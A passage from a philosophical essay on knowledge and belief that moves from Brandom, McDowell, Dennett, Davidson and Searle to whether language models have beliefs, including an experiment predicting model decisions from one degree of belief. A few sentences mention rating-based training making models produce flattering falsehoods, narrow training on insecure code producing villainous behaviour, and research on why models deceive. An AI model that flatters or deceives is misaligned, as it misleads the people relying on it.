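Brandom uses this difference between scorekeepers to explain what people do when they say that somebody knows something. Anna attributes a commitment to Ben, which corresponds to belief in the traditional analysis of knowledge. She also attributes to him an entitlement to it, which corresponds to justification. Finally, she undertakes the same commitment herself by agreeing that the vase is green, which corresponds to truth. Chloe doesn't endorse Ben's claim, so she doesn't take him to know that the vase is green.

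Brandom denies that the community has any special authority, so Ben doesn't know something just because other people think he does. Anna can be wrong about what Ben knows because she can be wrong about the vase. If it is white, Ben doesn't know that it is green, however many people agree with him. Still, Brandom mainly explains what it is to *take* someone to know something, so a philosopher who asked what it is to know something may feel that he has answered a related but different question.

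### The expert on Toltec pottery

Sellars required an observer to recognise the authority of her own reports. Brandom thinks this asks too much. In "Insights and Blind Spots of Reliabilism", an essay in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he describes an archaeologist who has handled so much Central American pottery that she can usually tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She finds herself believing that a fragment is Toltec but can't name any feature she goes by. She distrusts these beliefs and never publishes until she has done microscopic and chemical tests. Colleagues who have followed her work for years have noticed that her first impressions are reliable. When the tests show that a fragment is Toltec, it seems reasonable for her colleagues to say that she already knew.

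When she believes at first sight that a fragment is Toltec, her colleagues infer that it probably is. They move from her commitment to one of their own, and she doesn't have to make the inference herself. Brandom says this reinstates Sellars's point "at one remove of social perspective". The knower only has to be reliable, but the person who says that she knows must be able to cite her reliability as a reason.

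The archaeologist resembles BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, but is in one respect worse off, because she doubts her ability while Norman has no evidence for or against his. Most people will probably still find it easier to credit her with knowledge, because they have heard of experts with a trained eye and never met a clairvoyant. That explains their reaction but doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who accepts BonJour's story accepts that Norman's hunches are always right, and can therefore infer from his hunch that the President is in New York. So Brandom, like other reliabilists, seems to need to explain why Norman doesn't know this.

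It is also unclear whether the archaeologist believes anything before the tests. Brandom treats belief as a kind of commitment, and the archaeologist refuses to commit herself until she has the results. If she told a colleague who asked about the fragment "I can't tell yet", she would seem to have a hunch rather than a belief. The example works better if she absent-mindedly writes "Toltec" on the bag and only afterwards reminds herself not to trust her eye.

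### What reliabilists see and what they miss

Brandom credits reliabilists with noticing that people can know things they can't justify. But he objects when some of them infer that, because people can have knowledge without reasons in any particular case, they could have it without reasons in every case. He calls these philosophers "gonzo externalists". A footballer can score a goal without knowing the offside rule, but there would be no goals to score if nobody followed any rules. Similarly, Brandom thinks the archaeologist can hold a belief about a fragment without defending it only because she knows how to use reasons in general, and understands what would follow if the fragment were Toltec.

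Brandom also credits Goldman with seeing that a person's reliability depends on her surroundings. In Goldman's example, a driver sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts, and she can't tell the two apart from the road. He asks how much of the surroundings we should count. Suppose all ten barns in her village are real, the county contains those ten and ninety fakes, and the country contains 9,000 real barns and the same ninety fakes. If she believed "that's a barn" each time she passed a real or fake barn, she would be right every time in the village, 10% of the time in the county and about 99% of the time in the country.

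This is the generality problem again, applied to regions instead of processes. Brandom concludes that nothing in the world settles how reliable the driver is until somebody chooses a region, and that people choose one when they decide which inferences from her beliefs to endorse. On his view, calling someone reliable means treating her belief as a reason for one's own. He thinks reliabilists were right to emphasize reliability but didn't notice that they were talking about an inference from one person's belief to another's.

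Much of Brandom's case depends on the argument about barns. If the world did settle how reliable the archaeologist is, her colleagues' inference would be good whether or not anybody drew it. A reliabilist could then say that her reliability made her a knower and that her colleagues merely found out about it. In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) argues that Brandom's version of the generality problem doesn't undermine every account of this kind. He defends one on which a knower tracks the truth. Roughly, the conditional probability that she believes something is high given that it is true and low given that it is false.

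Another, simpler reply is that the driver's situation can limit which fakes matter, whatever an assessor chooses. If her car is nearly out of petrol and she can't leave the village today, fakes forty miles away don't make her belief less reliable. Such limits are often vague, so Brandom is right that "reliable" means little until someone specifies the conditions. But he hasn't shown that the choice of conditions is entirely up to the assessor.

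### The exchange with McDowell

Brandom offered most of this as a friendly amendment. He ends his 1995 reply to "Knowledge and the Internal" by saying that everything McDowell says is true and important, "but sometimes he leaves stuff out". According to Brandom, McDowell leaves out other people. McDowell had blamed a confined idea of reasons on the wish not to depend on how the world happens to be. Brandom thinks the trouble starts earlier, when philosophers consider each person's reasons in isolation from everyone else's.

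McDowell didn't regard the amendment as friendly. He replied in 2002 that Brandom had credited him with the opposite of his view. Brandom had denied that justification must rule out error and assumed that McDowell agreed. But McDowell had been arguing that justification can rule out error, as it does for someone who sees the real candle.

On Brandom's account, an onlooker considering the two rooms can treat the person in front of the mirror and the person in front of the real candle as equally entitled to say that there is a candle, while agreeing only with the second. To McDowell, this looks like the hybrid view again, now divided between two people. The person in the room supplies good but fallible reasons, and the onlooker supplies the truth.

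Brandom had already admitted that knowledge is "in a certain sense" a hybrid on his account. He thought this harmless, because the knower's perspective and the onlooker's both lie within the space of reasons. That distinguishes his view from the one McDowell had attacked, but it doesn't give the person in front of the real candle a better reason than the person in front of the mirror, which is what McDowell was asking for. Brandom's onlooker can say that the person in front of the real candle sees it. On a scorekeeping account, he is then crediting her with a claim and endorsing it himself, whereas for McDowell he is stating the reason she has.

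*Sellars and the Space of Reasons* takes up a different question, whether knowledge from observation requires any concession to externalism. Brandom argues that an observer who had to be able to justify her report by citing her reliability would have to present the report as the conclusion of an inference. She could do that only afterwards, since a report she reached by inference wouldn't be an observation, and Brandom doesn't think even that is required. McDowell rejects the assumption that all justification is inferential. His example of the good light is meant to show that an observer can cite something her knowledge depends on without using it as a premise, and can do so while she is looking.

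This defence convincingly shows that Sellars is consistent, but it doesn't show that his requirement is correct. The archaeologist is a good test case. By Sellars's standard, she doesn't know that the fragment is Toltec when she first looks at it, because she doesn't think she can tell by looking. If her colleagues said she already knew, they would, by that standard, be complimenting her rather than stating a fact. Their description seems more natural once the tests have confirmed that she was right. But both she and a museum deciding whether to buy the fragment would want to see the tests.

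Brandom also gives conscious experience no essential role in observation, though most people would consider it central. On his view, as McDowell (2019) describes it in *Why is Sellars’s essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, an observer is someone who responds reliably to things by making claims about them, and what she is conscious of at the time is a detail about how she does it. The usual example is the chicken-sexer, who supposedly sorts male chicks from female ones with no idea what he is going by. McDowell argues that Sellars didn't hold this view, but doesn't try to refute it. Brandom takes "It looks green" to be a way of holding back from the claim that something is green, whereas the passages McDowell quotes leave little doubt that Sellars takes it to be a report of the speaker's experience.

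McDowell and Brandom disagree about where a knower's entitlement comes from. McDowell thinks it comes from her own awareness of how things are, and that she must therefore be able to vouch for it herself. Brandom thinks it can depend on a connection between her and the world that only other people know about, and that those people can recognise the entitlement. So a machine with no experiences could be an observer on Brandom's account, as long as it could make claims, but on McDowell's it could not be an observer in the sense that people are.

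### Language models in the game

A text-only language model is more like the blind woman than the parrot. It can't respond to red things, but it usually gets the connections between sentences about red things right. Arai and Tsugawa argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) that Brandom's theory of meaning therefore suits such models better than theories that explain meaning by truth and reference.

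Part of their case concerns inference. People infer "This is a fruit" directly from "This is an apple", without a hidden premise that all apples are fruit. Sellars and Brandom call this material inference, and they think it comes before formal logic. Language models learn such connections from examples rather than from programmed rules of logic. Arai and Tsugawa find a similar fit in how models handle pronouns. Brandom explains reference through anaphora, in which a later word takes its meaning from an earlier one. When the language model BERT processes the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", it links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig", without perceiving a pig.

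Their claim that language models don't represent the world is less convincing. They imagine replacing "Apples are red" throughout the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and say the model would then get the colour of apples wrong. The blind woman would make the same mistake if everyone she knew conspired to tell her that apples are rainbow-colored, but we would still take her belief to be about apples.

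Learning a pattern is also different from making an inference. For Brandom, a person can be right or wrong to make an inference, so inferring is more than a tendency to put one sentence after another. Arai and Tsugawa look for this normative element in the later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers, and they treat a low rating as a sanction. But an owner who gives a parrot a nut only when it says "red" at the right moment teaches it when to make the sound, and this doesn't make the parrot a speaker. Raters may also like a flattering falsehood, and training on their ratings will then make the model produce it more often even though it is incorrect.

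Arai and Tsugawa know that Brandom distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do. They suggest that the same practice can involve norms when viewed from the inside and mere dispositions when viewed from the outside. This may be true of human practices, but to apply it here, they would need to show that the model, like the raters, is inside the practice.

They list several misfits themselves:

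- Brandom reserves concepts for rational creatures, and they leave open whether a language model is one.
- His theory deals in whole claims, such as "The vase is red", while a neural network computes with continuous quantities.
- He treats assertion as the basic use of language, and it is unclear whether anything in a model separates asserting from other uses, such as greeting someone.
- He holds that the world itself has a conceptual structure, which sits badly with their view that language models have nothing to do with the structure of the world.

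The problem about continuous quantities seems the least serious, because scorekeepers go by what a speaker says and does, and nobody has found sentences in the brain either. The doubt about assertion is more serious, because without assertions scorekeepers have no commitments to record. Arai and Tsugawa add in a note that Brandom's own version of the theory includes perception, so models that also take in images could come closer to it than text-only models.

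Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, reaches a more modest conclusion on his blog, Deontologistics. Doug Belshaw summarises the argument in a post named after Wolfendale's phrase, *LLMs are “in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it”*. Wolfendale grants that current models have no beliefs, no intentions and no stable view of the world, but he denies that their output is meaningless. Most people who talk about black holes or bowel cancer rely on experts to connect their words with the world, and a model's sentences may get their content from human language in a similar way. He compares the output to a rumour, which people can interpret, question and try to trace to its source even if nobody in particular meant to say it. Wolfendale thinks people differ from current models because we can ask a person for her reasons, and she may change her views as a result.

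A rumour can be true and can contradict another rumour, but nobody can hold a rumour responsible for anything. If a language model outputs "The vase is red" and Anna repeats this to her husband, she is the one committed to the claim, not the model. She may well be entitled to it, provided she knows that the model is usually right about such things. She then makes the same kind of inference as the archaeologist's colleagues. People also make this kind of inference from thermometer readings, so her entitlement doesn't show that the model knows what colour the vase is.

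Wolfendale's contrast may be too sharp, since a model will often withdraw an answer when somebody objects to it, and give a reason as well, though that reason may have had nothing to do with the answer. But the withdrawal usually doesn't last. If Ben admits to Anna that the vase is green and then tells the next customer that it is red, he has done something wrong, and Anna could challenge him. A language model may well repeat a withdrawn answer in its next conversation, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change its weights. Some products store notes between conversations, which would let Anna hold a model to what it told her last week, but the next customer would probably have to raise the objection again.

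## Interpretationism: to have beliefs is to behave as a believer would

When Ben tells Anna that the vase is red, she can hold him to it, but she can also use what he said to predict what he will do. If another customer asks for something red, he will probably fetch the vase. Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs simply by behaving in ways that people can predict well when they treat it as a rational believer, whether or not it can answer for what it says.

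### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An engineer who uses the laws of physics to work out when a spring will snap takes the physical stance. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven and expects it to ring then takes the design stance, because she assumes that the clock works as its makers intended and needn't know what is inside. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

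In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines Mrs Gardner answering the phone in her kitchen. A visitor hears her ask her husband whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner and tell him to pick up some wine. The visitor can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who knew the position of every particle in the town could predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation. Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

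To show that something has beliefs, the intentional stance has to give us predictions that we couldn't easily get otherwise. Without this condition, far too many things would seem to count as believers. We could predict a thermometer perfectly by supposing that it believes the room is at 20°C and wants to report this honestly, but we could easily predict its reading without mentioning beliefs. The same is true of Dennett's example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett is more willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, which responds to cold by warming the room. If engineers gave it more ways of sensing the room and more ways of warming it, it would behave more and more like a believer, and he sees no point at which it would suddenly become one.

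The stance can also suggest experiments. In a 1983 paper on animal behaviour, Dennett applied it to the vervet monkeys' leopard call. A monkey might call simply because leopards frighten it, because it wants the other monkeys to climb, or because it wants them to believe that there is a leopard. If fright alone produced the call, a monkey travelling by itself should call too, but Dennett reports that lone vervets climb in silence. He also repeats Seyfarth's story of a monkey who was on the losing side of a fight and gave the leopard call when there was no leopard, and both sides ran up the trees. One story proves little, as Dennett knew. But each hypothesis about what the monkey believes and wants predicts different behaviour, so observers can test which one predicts best.

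Dennett argues in "Real Patterns" (1991) that these beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. He counts a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a certain arrangement of five cells that are on, and it reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict much of the grid's behaviour without calculating each cell, provided nothing gets in a glider's way. A glider is made up only of cells, but it would be odd to call it a fiction. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns in behaviour in much the same sense.

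A real pattern can have exceptions, so beliefs can be real patterns even though people are only roughly rational. But many philosophers dislike one consequence of the view. If two interpreters described the same person's beliefs differently and their predictions were equally good, Dennett would say that no deeper fact makes one of them right. Such ties must be rare for everyday beliefs. When Mr Gardner comes home with the wine, no other explanation works nearly as well as that he believed his boss was coming to dinner.

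### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" concerns understanding more than belief. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason for doing this is that the cuckoo will then get all the food, but the chick needn't know the reason, because natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way. Dennett finds a similar idea in Alan Turing's work on computing. Computers used to be people who understood arithmetic, and Turing showed that a machine could do the sums without understanding anything.

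Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made of further competences, such as noticing a mistake or adapting a method to a new problem. It isn't a separate ingredient that cuckoos and calculators lack. McDowell's capacity to step back from an inclination would be one of these competences, though a very sophisticated one. So Dennett's phrase doesn't settle whether a language model understands anything. If a model could produce correct answers but do nothing else with them, it would have competence without comprehension. The more it can do with an answer, the less reason Dennett's view gives us to say that it lacks comprehension.

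### Davidson: no belief without the idea of error

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, also explains belief through interpretation, but he is much less willing to say that animals have beliefs. He imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. She has to work out what his words mean and what he believes at the same time, and she can only start by assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If he says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, for example, the word probably has something to do with rabbits. Davidson thinks that what a speaker believes is just what a fully informed interpreter could find out in this way.

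In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks at an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, Davidson finds no good way to decide whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He adds that nobody can have beliefs about trees without many general beliefs about them, such as that they grow and that they burn.

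Davidson also argues that a believer needs the concept of belief, and therefore the idea that a belief can be false. Suppose a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. Davidson says the man is surprised because he realizes his belief was false. Davidson thinks only creatures who talk to one another can get the idea of a false belief, since they can compare their responses to the same thing and discover disagreements.

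Neither argument seems strong enough. The first shows at most that the dog's belief is hard to put into our words. As for the second, when the dog finally sees the cat in the maple, it leaves the oak and barks at the maple. The dog has corrected its mistake, and it is unclear why having a belief should also require thinking of the mistake as a mistake. By Davidson's standard, the toddler who heads for the biscuits has no beliefs either.

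A language model might come closer than the dog to meeting Davidson's conditions, because it uses language and can write sensibly about false beliefs. But Davidson also thought that an interpreter must see what a speaker is responding to in a world they share. Someone who only exchanges typed messages with a model can't watch it respond to things in that world, such as rabbits.

### The Chinese room

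John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside push in slips of paper covered with characters. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and pushes out the characters it prescribes. One slip contains a story about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and another contains a question about whether the customer ate it. The man answers in Chinese that the customer didn't, without knowing what any of the slips mean. If the rule book is good enough, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by running a program, because the man has everything the program could give the computer.

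The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the boxes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

An interpretationist can accept that story and describe it differently. If you ask the man in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he has no idea what you are talking about, but if you ask him in Chinese, he gives the right answer. The best way to predict him is to treat him as two believers who share a body, and when Searle imagines being the man, he imagines being only the English-speaking one. This reply shows that the man's ignorance isn't enough to prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, though it doesn't prove that something does.

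Others reply that the room has no connection with hamburgers, but that a robot with cameras and arms could have such a connection. Searle says the cameras would only give the man more symbols. But the interpretationist has a good reason to care about the robot, because a believer does more than talk. For example, a hungry person who believes there is a hamburger on the counter can go and get it.

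If Searle is right about the Chinese room, understanding can't consist in correct behaviour, but correct behaviour could still be excellent evidence of understanding. If a stranger in Beijing answered questions in fluent Chinese, Searle himself would surely conclude from the answers alone that the stranger understood the questions.

### The machine that looks up every reply

Block's look-up machine is a harder case, because it clearly has no subtle program hidden inside it. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block imagines a huge team of programmers preparing for a conversation of at most an hour. They work out every remark that a person might type, choose a sensible reply to each, work out every remark that might follow, and so on until the hour is up. During a conversation, the machine finds a stored exchange that begins in the same way and types the next line. Block says that the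 machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

Nobody could build a machine that looks up all its replies in a store of conversations, because the store would be too large. If a person has a thousand possible remarks at each turn, then after 27 turns the store would need 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ different conversations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett therefore argued that behaviour remains a safe test in practice, since any real machine that kept up an unrestricted conversation would have to do something cleverer than look up its replies.

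That reply is good if the question is whether conversation is evidence of a mind, but it doesn't help much with the question of what having a mind consists in, because Block needs only a machine that is possible in principle. An interpretationist can either say that the machine has beliefs, which is hard to accept, or add that a believer mustn't produce its behaviour by looking it up. The second option seems better and requires only a small change to the view, but it means that behaviour alone isn't the criterion for having beliefs.

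Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more modest use of behaviour, arguing that we may ascribe beliefs to something that converses coherently unless we find a reason not to. A pattern of failures would be one such reason. If a pupil does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. A single odd failure shows much less, because it may have another cause. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few multi-letter chunks, so the error resembles poor eyesight more than poor arithmetic. People make strange mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark.

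### Treating language models as believers

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). They formulate it as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the beliefs and desires should also form a coherent and fairly simple set. Otherwise, one could fit any behaviour by inventing enough peculiar beliefs. If a user mentions that she is a vegetarian and the model later leaves steakhouses out of a list of restaurants, the simple explanation is that it believes she is a vegetarian and wants to suggest somewhere she can eat.

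Goldstein calls this view "objective interpretationism", because he doesn't think that such beliefs are merely "as if". In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, he compares beliefs with tectonic plates. He says that plates exist if and only if geologists' best theory includes them, and that beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. He adds that the theory needn't mention any structured inner representations. The newsletter's author replies that geologists accept plates as things that cause earthquakes. That is a fair challenge, since a belief that only summarised behaviour wouldn't obviously cause any of it. Goldstein could answer that a good summary also covers what a system would have done in other circumstances, but whether that is enough for causation is a general question, not one specific to language models.

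Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a different reason for taking such beliefs seriously. Much of what a model produces may get its meaning from what people have written, like the rumour in Wolfendale's comparison. But a model can also invent a name for a new thing and go on using it. The name can't simply have inherited its reference, because nobody had used it for that thing before. If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can explain the name's reference as we would if a person had invented it. Interpretationism makes this explanation easier to accept, because it doesn't require a model to be conscious, or even intelligent, to have beliefs and intentions.

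In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use a different argument to reach the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then use general connections between mental capacities to argue that anything that does this must have many other capacities. No step of the argument depends on what happens inside the network. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, can't help us discover its mental states.

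We ascribe beliefs to one another without inner evidence, and did so long before anyone had heard of neurons, so such evidence can't be necessary in general. But it might still be useful when the behaviour is in dispute. If you suspected that your pen-pal was a look-up machine, you could learn a great deal by opening it. And a sceptic won't accept "ChatGPT understood the question" as an observation, since she will say that what she observed was a correct sentence on a screen.

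Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they reject, as Millière and Buckner do, the inference from "it predicts text" to "it is just a text predictor". A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding, she has given up her scepticism, and if it doesn't, she has assumed her conclusion. This reply is too quick, because she could mean every sentence the model produces, which assumes nothing either way. Dennett has a better answer, that explaining all of people's behaviour without mentioning beliefs doesn't show that they have none. His Martian physicist can explain every movement in Mrs Gardner's kitchen in this way, though Mrs Gardner believes that the boss is coming to dinner.

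### Shanahan's objection

Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare language model isn't a believer. By "bare" he meant the network and its trained weights, without the program that manages a conversation. Someone who gives such a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. The same is true of "Twinkle twinkle". Shanahan thinks that knowing which word probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that the model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

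Shanahan considered the whole dialogue system separately. In his example, the program adds a hidden script before each question, describing a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the script. Shanahan said that it at least made sense to ask whether such a system had beliefs, but that a simple one had none, because it couldn't check its sentences against the world or against what other speakers say. He allowed that a different system might one day have beliefs.

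Predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, but a system might predict "Burundi" because it has a belief about Burundi, just as a pupil might fill in the blank on a worksheet because she knows some geography. Shanahan also claimed that nothing inside a bare model could be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Researchers have since used probes to test this claim about inner workings. His point about checking was stronger against the systems of 2022 than it is against current ones, many of which can search the web, run programs and examine photographs.

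### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

We can test whether the intentional stance works on a particular model. The predictions have to rely on something that works as a belief does, because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built a test around this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

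Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases from each of three domains. Each case had one unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was a werewolf, or whether a survey experiment had produced a higher average result under one condition than under the other. Each model gave 16 separate outputs per case. Three were judgements of likelihood, given as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player.

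If a model has a degree of belief z that this patient has the disease, that one number should lie behind all 16 outputs. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of choosing action j depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because βⱼ is positive, the response is monotone, so a model that is surer of the disease is always more likely to recommend screening. A large βⱼ means that it switches abruptly from one choice to the other, and αⱼ and βⱼ together fix the value of z at which it switches. The probability that the model states may vary at random around z. These restrictions matter, because a single number could encode any behaviour whatever if its relation to the outputs were complicated enough.

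After estimating the α's and β's on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index. For screening, this is the proportion of pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't, that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, did not improve the predictions.

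Twelve of the decisions were the same four problems presented in three ways. In one version, the model should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. In another, it can accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet's average gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive exactly when p is above one third. At a probability of 40% the bet gains 0.2 points on average, and at 30% it loses 0.1. The remaining version makes missing a sick patient twice as costly as screening a healthy one. Not screening then costs 2p on average and screening costs 1 − p, and these are also equal at one third. In general, odds of r to 1 correspond to a threshold of 1/(r + 1), so 19 to 1 corresponds to 5%. The equivalence holds only for someone who cares about the average result and not about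 risk.

Weaker models often treated these versions differently, and many needed a higher probability before they would act when the action was a bet. The strongest model showed little of this. Smolin and Wilder also estimated the relation between z and the decisions from two framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. They repeated the test across domains, and then across framings and domains together. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. In the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

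Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state. They tested only one-off decisions, and they warn that models may form and revise these states quite differently from people.

A hospital's risk calculator illustrates the sceptic's point. It might compute a probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure, then apply whatever threshold the doctor enters. One number would predict all its outputs almost perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it believed the patient was ill. The capable language models differ in that the same simple relation carries over from patients to werewolves, and they get their thresholds from instructions in ordinary English. That makes them much closer to believers than a thermometer is. But the instructions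 also supply the goal. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people answer questions because they want something and believe that answering will help. We learn little from the experiment about what a model would do with its degrees of belief if nobody told it what was at stake.

A coherent degree of belief is also not the same as knowledge. Smolin and Wilder measured how well one output predicts another, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could have scored just as well.

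### Which thing would have the beliefs

If a language model does behave like a believer, it is hard to say what the believer is. Among the candidates Beckmann and Butlin set out is the model itself, meaning the network's design and weights. But the same weights take part in many conversations at once, and may produce a geography tutor in one and a pirate who thinks the Earth is flat in another. No simple set of beliefs predicts what both will say. The hardware isn't a promising candidate either, because a single conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, while each server also handles other people's conversations.

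Many philosophers therefore prefer to identify the believer with something tied to a single conversation. Goldstein thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers speaks more cautiously of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, and identifies these quasi-agents with conversation threads. A thread can survive a change of model, as when a company's program passes a difficult question to a slower model. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the rival "virtual instance" view, on which such a change brings in a new believer.

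Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. A network runs afresh for each token, and he thinks that little apart from the transcript connects one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on numbers computed in earlier runs. In one model, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. But these numbers are less independent of the transcript than this suggests, because if the program deleted them, the same weights could compute them again from the text.

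Smolin and Wilder found some support for looking at individual conversations. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. The piece of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. But answers that followed one piece usually still helped predict those that followed another. So a model's answers seem to depend partly on something present in every conversation, which each conversation adds to or changes.

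Another candidate for the believer is a persona, a character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. Researchers have found that training a model narrowly on insecure computer code can make it behave like a villain in unrelated conversations, which suggests that characters are fairly stable in a model. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two views, that the believer is a persona within one conversation and that it is a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. According to Dung and Thormann (2026), researchers use "roleplay" in different and possibly contradictory ways when they explain why models deceive, so talk of characters needs some care.

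An interpretationist can attribute different beliefs to different believers. The belief that Paris is the capital of France might belong to the model across nearly all its conversations, while the belief that this user is a vegetarian belongs to one conversation. But the choice of believer matters to Anna. If the believer is a single conversation, a model that withdraws an answer on Monday and repeats it to someone else on Tuesday hasn't gone back on its withdrawal, because the believer that withdrew the answer took no part in Tuesday's conversation.

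## Representationalism: to have beliefs is to have inner states that guide behaviour

Smolin and Wilder could predict a capable model's decisions from one number, which they calculated from the model's other answers without looking inside the network. Representationalists think that whether the model believes anything depends on its inner states. On this view, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske both defended, the tourist believes that the cathedral is behind the market square because he has an inner state that represents it as being there and guides his behaviour in the way beliefs do. Together with his wish to see the cathedral, this state makes him turn at the square. Without such a state he wouldn't have the belief, however well he found his way.

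Representationalists can easily deny that Block's look-up machine has beliefs, because its stored reply about the cathedral does nothing except come out when somebody types the right question.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose one language model has an inner state that depends on whether a sentence is true, and another has a state that depends on whether people tend to say it. Both will answer that Paris is in France. Their answers may differ on whether we use only a tenth of our brains, which people often say but is false. A third model, whose state depends on what experts say, would also get that question right. Its answers would differ from the first model's only where the experts are wrong, and in those cases nobody could tell which model was right.

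If we doubt what a person believes, we can ask her to bet. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment rule, based on the Brier score, that rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is p, her expected payment changes with x at the rate

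2p(1 − x) − 2(1 − p)x = 2(p − x),

so she does best by announcing x = p. If she is 70% confident, announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while claiming to be certain earns her 70. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

On the other hand, researchers can read every unit in a network, change one, and repeat a question without the network remembering the first time, which nobody can do with the tourist's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They accept that many theories of belief don't require inner representations, and that people have long understood one another without looking inside each other's heads. Their claim is weaker than Fodor's, since it concerns where to find evidence of belief rather than what belief is. An interpretationist could accept it, though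 Cappelen and Dever don't think that research on a network's workings can reveal its mental states.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein want to find a mechanism by which a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to determine its output. They propose four standards that such a state can meet by degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The sentence "Paris is in France" and its negation can illustrate all four.

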